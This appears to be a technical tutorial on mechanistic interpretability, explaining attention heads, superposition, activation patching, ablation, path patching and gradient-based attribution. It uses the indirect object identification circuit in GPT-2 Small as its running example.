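# Reverse-engineering neural network circuits with sparse autoencoders and activation patching in mid-layer attention heads

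## Attention heads, neurons, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network, usually a language model, computes its outputs. Researchers try to find which internal parts of the model produce a given behaviour and what those parts calculate. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering source code from a compiled program. A language model never had source code, though. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets the numbers inside the model. One reason to study these internal parts is safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a model's behaviour can confirm that it has a capability but not that it lacks one.

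Much of the work of reverse-engineering transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses two tools. Activation patching replaces internal values in one run of a model with values from another to find which parts affect its output. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break those internal values into directions that people can often interpret.

### From tokens to a prediction

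A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model assigns to it as the next token. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

Every token position has a vector, which starts out as a learned embedding of the token (plus, in some models, an embedding of its position). This running vector is the residual stream. The model passes it through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and then an MLP part. Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

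$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell} \left( \text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell \right)$$

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream into logits. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a 768-dimensional stream. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so "head 7.3" is head 3 of layer 7.

Because the stream is a sum, a late layer can read what an early layer wrote, and the early contribution stays there unless something in between writes its negative. The stream also has no natural axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the 500th coordinate to mean anything by itself. Many neurons must share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer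 model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Those neurons sit in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) parts, which handle each position separately:

$$\text{mlp}(x) = \sum_k a_k\, w^{\text{out}}_k, \qquad a_k = \text{GeLU}\left(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot x\right)$$

Each $k$ indexes one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed input vector and passes the result through GeLU, a function that maps most negative numbers to about zero. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by GeLU's output and adds the product to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, four for each dimension of the stream.

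### What one attention head computes

Neurons never move information between positions. Attention heads do. At position $i$, a head compares the stream there with the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It starts by computing a query, keys and values, which in GPT-2 Small have 64 dimensions each:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The product of query and key gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

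$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, z_i$$

The vector $z_i$ is the head output in the sense of Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, who warn against confusing it with $h_i$, the vector that the head finally adds to the stream. The heads of a layer run side by side and their $h_i$ simply add up. (The equations omit bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each part reads it.)

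Because of the softmax, the attention a position gets depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Suppose the softmax covered only the three names in the prompt above. If "Mary" scores 2 points more than each "John", "Mary" gets 79% of the attention and each "John" gets about 11%. If all three score the same, each gets a third. "Mary" could have the same score in both cases, so attention to a position can rise just because other scores fall. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) list this as a limitation of their method, which explains individual scores but does not directly explain the resulting pattern.

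Substituting the first equations into the later ones shows that a head does two separable jobs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from those positions. Recording the attention weights and holding them fixed makes the rest of the head linear, and many later methods depend on this step.

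The split between QK and OV circuits also limits the model. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", its OV circuit pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit has access to all three words at once.

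Heads in different layers can build on each other. The standard example is an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it attends to B and raises B's logit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the OV circuit of such a head as ordinary copying. The QK circuit matches the current A against information at B that the previous token was A. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, has to put that information there first. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the earlier head alters the later head's keys. In Q-composition and V-composition, the earlier head alters the later head's queries and values, respectively.

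### Features and superposition

Most work in the field assumes that a vector in the stream, or a head output, is approximately a sum of meaningful directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, which researchers take to stand for one concept or function, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Researchers have not settled on what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last without committing to it. Barez and colleagues also require causal evidence, so a feature must predict the concept, and changing the feature must change behaviour connected with the concept. They allow for shapes other than straight directions.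 They also caution that if pushing a model along some direction makes it refuse requests, that direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal.

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, because their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

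Superposition causes interference, since reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, this readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. Interference therefore does little damage when features are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

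Training can therefore produce superposition, but according to the 2022 paper, it was "very unclear" how far the toy results carry over to real language models.

### Polysemantic neurons and polysemantic heads

Researchers adopted the idea of superposition largely to explain polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated roles. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects behaviour connected with both.

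Heads can be polysemantic as well, but their outputs are less constrained than a neuron's. A neuron only ever adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it fires for both French text and car parts, later layers receive a multiple of the same vector in either case and need other neurons to tell the two apart. A head in GPT-2 Small has a $z$ of 64 numbers, and its output can point in many directions. It can write unrelated behaviours along different directions, which later layers can distinguish from this head alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an Anthropic tool for inspecting heads, concludes that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

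The second half of that claim needs a qualification, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition as it is usually defined. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each lie along one neuron. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles and do not outnumber the dimensions. A narrower claim still holds, which is that a polysemantic head can sometimes be understood from its own output, while a polysemantic neuron cannot.

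Luger and colleagues found an early attention head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that has three distinct behaviours. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from a line break to the previous line break, which helps to compute the width of the line. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, but the researchers could not say whether the head is free of superposition.

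Most attention heads seem to be polysemantic, at least in GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of its 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all related. The other 90% or so had more than one role, although this count relies on human judgement of a small sample. A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, a hypothesis known as attention superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the components it extracts from attention layers usually span more than one head.

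### Heads in the middle layers

A mid-layer head is a head in roughly the middle half of a model's layers, which for GPT-2 Small means layers 4 to 9. These boundaries come from the same inspection by Kissane and colleagues, who found mostly features for single tokens, word pairs and other syntax in layers 0 to 3. The features in layers 4 to 9 were more abstract, such as those for families of related verbs or for phrases about reasoning and justification. Layer 10 still had some complex concepts, but the features in the last layer were again mainly for grammatical adjustments. Other models may divide at different depths.

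Mid-layer heads are hard to interpret because they often respond to features that earlier layers have written at a token, and the token itself may be irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a mid-layer head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a". The mid-layer head was responding to the mismatch between countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. This swap tests only the "Ivory Coast" side of the match, and the evidence for the features at "a" is a breakdown of the attention score. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues found heads that pick out the right option in a multiple-choice question by matching a "correct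 answer" feature, which a list of attended tokens would not reveal.

### A test case: indirect object identification

The prompt about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used this task in what was then the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Each prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the subject, and stops where the other name should come. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

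GPT-2 Small does this well. Over 100,000 prompts, its logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on IOI. The figures probably differ because "Mary" can be more probable than "John" but less probable than some third word. In the 2022 data, the right name had an average probability of 49%.

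Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit, a small set of connected model parts responsible for it. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four mid-layer heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry that information to the final "to". There it alters the queries of later "name mover" heads, which then attend less to "John", and so more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads fit the pattern of the Zambian example because they carry the position of the first "John", which earlier heads had written at the second. They also carry the name itself from the second "John", but this has less effect.

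Each node in this circuit is a whole attention head. Other researchers use features as nodes, which gives a more detailed account and suits heads that have several roles.

Researchers reverse-engineer circuits in roughly the same order each time. They first locate the heads and neurons that matter for a behaviour, usually by activation patching. Then they decompose the activity of those parts into features, commonly with a sparse autoencoder. Next they connect the features by working out which earlier ones cause a head to attend where it does and which later ones depend on the head's output. Finally they verify the circuit, for example by ablating (removing the contribution of) every part outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

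## Finding the heads that matter with activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a head by changing the head's output partway through a run and measuring how the answer changes. The head's attention pattern isn't enough to establish this, because it only shows which positions the head draws on.

The method needs two prompts that have different right answers but are otherwise as alike as possible. For the IOI task, a common pair is:

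- **Clean:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- **Corrupted:** "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")

Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

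1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (store) the output of every head at every position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output at one position with the cached clean value. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.

Researchers then repeat the third run for every head and position. Each prompt in this pair has 14 tokens and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a full sweep takes 2,016 runs. Zhang and Nanda cut this to 144 by patching each head at all positions at once, and averaged the results over 500 prompts. In large models, researchers often use attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients.

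The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a normalised effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The head's score is then (1.0 + 3.0) / (3.5 + 3.0) = 4.0 / 6.5 ≈ 0.62, so restoring its clean output recovers about 62% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a negative score means the head's clean output pushes the model towards the wrong name. Scores for different heads need not add up to 1, because restoring an early head also changes the later heads that depend on it.

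Overwriting a head's $z$ has the same effect on later layers as overwriting its $h$. Overwriting keys or values is riskier in newer models, where several heads often share them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by patching $z$ separately for each head.

### The IOI circuit, head by head

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues is so detailed that other researchers use it to check their patching methods. These are its seven classes of heads:

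| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and pass on similar information |
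| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

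Half of the 26 heads are in layers 4 to 9, including all the induction and S-inhibition heads. Some heads fit their classes only loosely. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers.

Nobody knows for certain that this circuit is right, so a method that gives a different result is not necessarily wrong. Still, comparing results against the circuit makes it easy to see when two versions of patching give different answers.

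### Choosing what to corrupt

Patching finds only the parts of a model that process what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian translation of the prompt locates the parts that represent the language, and the parts that recall the city may not show up.

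Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter for IOI. They corrupted the prompt in different ways, restored each head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the table, "noise" means adding random numbers to a token's embedding.

| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
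| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
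| New names for "Mary" and the first "John" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| New names for "Mary" and the first "John" | Probability | 9.9 | none |

Changing the second "John" picks out three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Changing the two earlier names picks out all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads, probably because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt. Steering later heads away from "John" has little effect if there is no "Mary" for them to copy, so only patching a head that has already copied "Mary" can restore the answer.

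No row of the table recovers more than eight of the 26 heads. A researcher who ran only one of these sweeps would be misled, especially about the mid-layer heads, which dominate some rows and are nearly absent from others. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise corrupting different tokens in turn.

More recent work treats the corrupted prompt as part of the definition of the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it over a random one. Their benchmark gives everyone the same set of corrupted prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) corrupts multiple-choice questions in two ways, changing either the letter of the right option or its content, which separates choosing an answer from finding its label.

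Mueller and colleagues also stress that the model must already be able to do the task. In their tests, GPT-2 Small answered 92% of IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of very easy multiple-choice questions, so there would be little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit.

### Swapped tokens or random noise

Finding a well-matched second prompt can be difficult. Kevin Meng and colleagues avoided the problem in 2022 by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They used this method to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, retrieves facts in its middle MLP layers.

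Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with swapped tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped tokens. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Part of the peak came from restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. But for addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

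Noise probably causes problems because it puts the model into a state it never enters in normal use. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. If the second name is swapped, they attend to the other name in the same way. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then brings back only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. Noise also makes head 0.10 look harmful on two of the three measures, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps. The head is in the first layer and receives the noisy embedding directly.

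Patching with noise also reveals heads with a more general role. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noise through mid-layer head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and feeding it through head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Patching in the value from a prompt with a different number left it at about 88% for both heads. The researchers suspect that these two heads help to recognise that the token is a number, regardless of which one. Swapping one number for another preserves that information, so it misses the heads that noise reveals. They caution that without a known right answer, nobody can be certain which result better reflects the model's mechanism.

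For locating a specific behaviour, swapped tokens are the better default. Noise remains an option when no suitable prompt of the same length exists.

### Logit difference, probability or KL divergence

The logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a head can add a fixed amount to a token's logit, but the effect on the token's probability depends on what that probability was before. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%, but raises 30% to 76%. The logit difference changes by the same amount in both cases. It also doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, and such a head would otherwise look like part of the IOI circuit.

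Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. After the second "John" is swapped, "Mary" has an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022 and therefore missed Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of −0.027 for harmful heads, although the logit difference showed it clearly. The choice of measure also affects which positions look important. In the factual recall experiment with swapped tokens, effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

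KL divergence compares the patched run's whole next-token distribution with the clean run's. It is useful when there is no obvious pair of answers to compare, and it detects both helpful and harmful heads. However, it also detects changes unrelated to the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer and a patch can therefore raise the logit difference simply by damaging the model. In the worked example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 3.0 / 6.5 ≈ 0.46, as if it had restored nearly half of the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately exposes this, because the logit for "John" will have fallen but the logit for "Mary" won't have risen.

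Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They advise against using accuracy for exploratory work, because many heads make real contributions that are too small to change the top answer. Later researchers have mostly followed this advice. Mueller and colleagues adopted the logit difference for their benchmark, while noting that no measure is perfect, and *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses it for models that process both images and text.

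### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

The procedure so far, called denoising, inserts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising instead inserts corrupted values into a clean run. Neither term refers to Gaussian noise. Denoising shows whether a head's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether that output is necessary to maintain it.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B both send a later head the signal that "John" is repeated, and either signal is enough. If a researcher noises only A, B still sends the signal and the model still answers "Mary". Noising only B also leaves the answer unchanged, so both heads look irrelevant. But denoising either one restores the answer completely.

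Now suppose that the later head needs both signals. Noising A breaks the behaviour, and so does noising B. But denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B's output is still corrupted. With the clean and corrupted logit differences from before, patching head A alone gives:

| How A and B combine | Noising A (starts at 3.5) | Denoising A (starts at −3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3.5, no change | 3.5, fully restored |
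| Both are needed | −3.0, fully broken | −3.0, no change |
| Each adds half | 0.25, half broken | 0.25, half restored |

In denoising, restoring a late head's clean output can restore the behaviour even while earlier heads remain corrupted, because that output already reflects what the earlier heads contributed to it. Denoising therefore tends to find a cross-section of the circuit, while noising is better at finding a whole chain of heads.

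Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, and Heimersheim and Nanda used made-up circuits to explain how noising and denoising differ. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of patching on the connections in GPT-2 Small and classified each connection by which kind found it. Connections found only by noising are jointly necessary, those found only by denoising are redundant, and those found by both have independent effects that add up.

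Their checks on IOI mostly fitted this scheme. Cutting one of two redundant connections had little effect, while cutting one of two jointly necessary connections did about as much damage as cutting both. Redundant connections nearly always came from heads of the same class, and jointly necessary ones typically came from heads of different classes. The sorting works only if both searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

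Combining the two directions also produced more complete circuits. Removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But they were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mainly theoretical so far. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on how circuits change during further training, has since used the same combination.

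Denoising is the wrong tool for some questions. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which one worked example contradicts the others. Some heads detect the conflict, and later heads resolve it. Restoring clean values in the detecting heads removes the conflict, so those heads wrongly appear to resolve it. The researchers instead measured each head's direct contribution to the logits.

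### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a head's contribution without using a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another random prompt. Noising with a matched prompt is a more controlled version of resample ablation.

Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". A mean over ordinary IOI prompts would still have contained the information that some name is repeated, which they wanted to remove. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that the mean preserved the grammar at each position.

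Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can hurt a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects a head's importance, so to reduce spoofing they replace the head's output with the constant that harms performance least.

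For the median head or MLP layer on IOI, this optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this reckoning, most of the damage from the standard ablations is spoofing. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the model's parts with the ranking from matched-prompt patching. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

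The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less when researchers remove a few very important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between repeats. The two methods can give different results for weaker heads. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of models trained to reason, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers kept zero ablation, but interpreted a large drop as evidence only that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

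Any such result needs a comparison with other heads. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, which makes the 40% drop convincing. Random ablation did more damage in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), where accuracy on step-by-step problems fell from 66% to 0% when the selected heads were zero-ablated and to 38% when random heads were ablated. Ablating a third set, selected by the same procedure but with random activations patched in, lowered accuracy to 12.5%, so most of the drop did not depend on having found the right heads.

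*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applies similar controls to patching. One control patches the same number of heads from outside the circuit. The other patches the circuit's heads, but from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, so any remaining effect cannot depend on the particular tokens. The researchers attribute an effect to the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

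### Path patching

Ordinary patching shows that a head matters but not which later parts depend on it. If restoring head 8.6 brings back the right answer, it may have changed the logits directly or acted through any head in layers 9 to 11. Path patching tests one connection at a time. To test whether a sender head affects a receiver head's queries, Wang and colleagues used these steps:

1. Cache the activations on an IOI prompt and on a matched prompt with three unrelated names.
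2. Run the IOI prompt with the sender's output replaced by its value on the other prompt. Hold every other head at its original IOI value, but let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the queries that the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the IOI prompt normally, except that the receiver gets the recorded queries, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads' outputs are held fixed in the second step, so the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. The same steps work for keys, values or the final logits.

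Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from single connections to any set of paths through a model, which lets researchers test a complete explanation. They used it to test the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% means matching the model's loss on every token and 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads. The textbook account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 73.5% after they let the heads use more of the preceding tokens and added paths for a second behaviour,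 in which one head raised the odds of any earlier token appearing again.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backward from the logits. They first tested the path from every head to the logits at the final token, "to". Cutting the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while cutting those from 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. The first three heads attended mainly to the correct name. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' OV circuits. The input name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

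The next step was to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". The paths into their queries that mattered most came from the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads give about half their attention to the second "John". Their values there depend on the duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys depend on the previous token heads.

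To measure the position and name signals of the S-inhibition heads separately, the researchers patched all four heads with outputs from altered prompts. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name, but its first occurrence is where "Mary" stands in the original. Patching from such prompts reversed the position signal and left the name signal intact. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits these results well:

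$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}}$$

Here each $S$ is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the name is an unrelated one. The position signal therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name signal. It probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since patching from prompts with a longer opening left the logit difference unchanged. A longer opening shifts both occurrences by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same.

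Knocking out all three name movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although it should have ruined the model's performance. The backup name movers took over, which is an example of self-repair.

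## When a patching score misleads

The 5% drop is a correct measurement, but a researcher who relied on it would discard the three heads that contribute most to the answer. Patching scores can mislead in other ways. Large models have so many parts that researchers often estimate the scores from gradients, and these estimates can be far off. A patch can also put the model into a state it never reaches by itself, or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

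### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching takes a separate run for each model part at each token position. On a single 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. It needs one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which calculates how the output measure would respond to a tiny change in each internal value.

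Let $M(a)$ be the measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make to $a$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The attribution patching estimate is exact if $M$ changes linearly from $a$ to $a + \delta$, but attention often doesn't. When only one position's score changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves the sigmoid's input from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of 0.0025 × (−12) ≈ −0.03, which makes an important component look irrelevant.

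Kramár and colleagues avoid this saturation problem by recomputing the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and using gradients only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs. In an example with Pythia-12B, an open research model, the fix accounted for most of the improvement in finding attention components that the plain estimate had missed.

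They also found that the gradient estimate can miss a head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total shrinks to 0.01. Their fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Their method AtP\* combines the two fixes.

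Recomputing one softmax doesn't fully solve the problem for mid-layer heads. Patching a head's $z$ bypasses that head's own softmax, but the head may work by changing a later head's queries. In that case, the gradient must still pass through the later head's softmax.

### Following the curve

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy that averages the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one. In the sigmoid example, five evenly spaced points give an average slope of 0.084 and an estimate of −1.005, close to the true value of −0.995.

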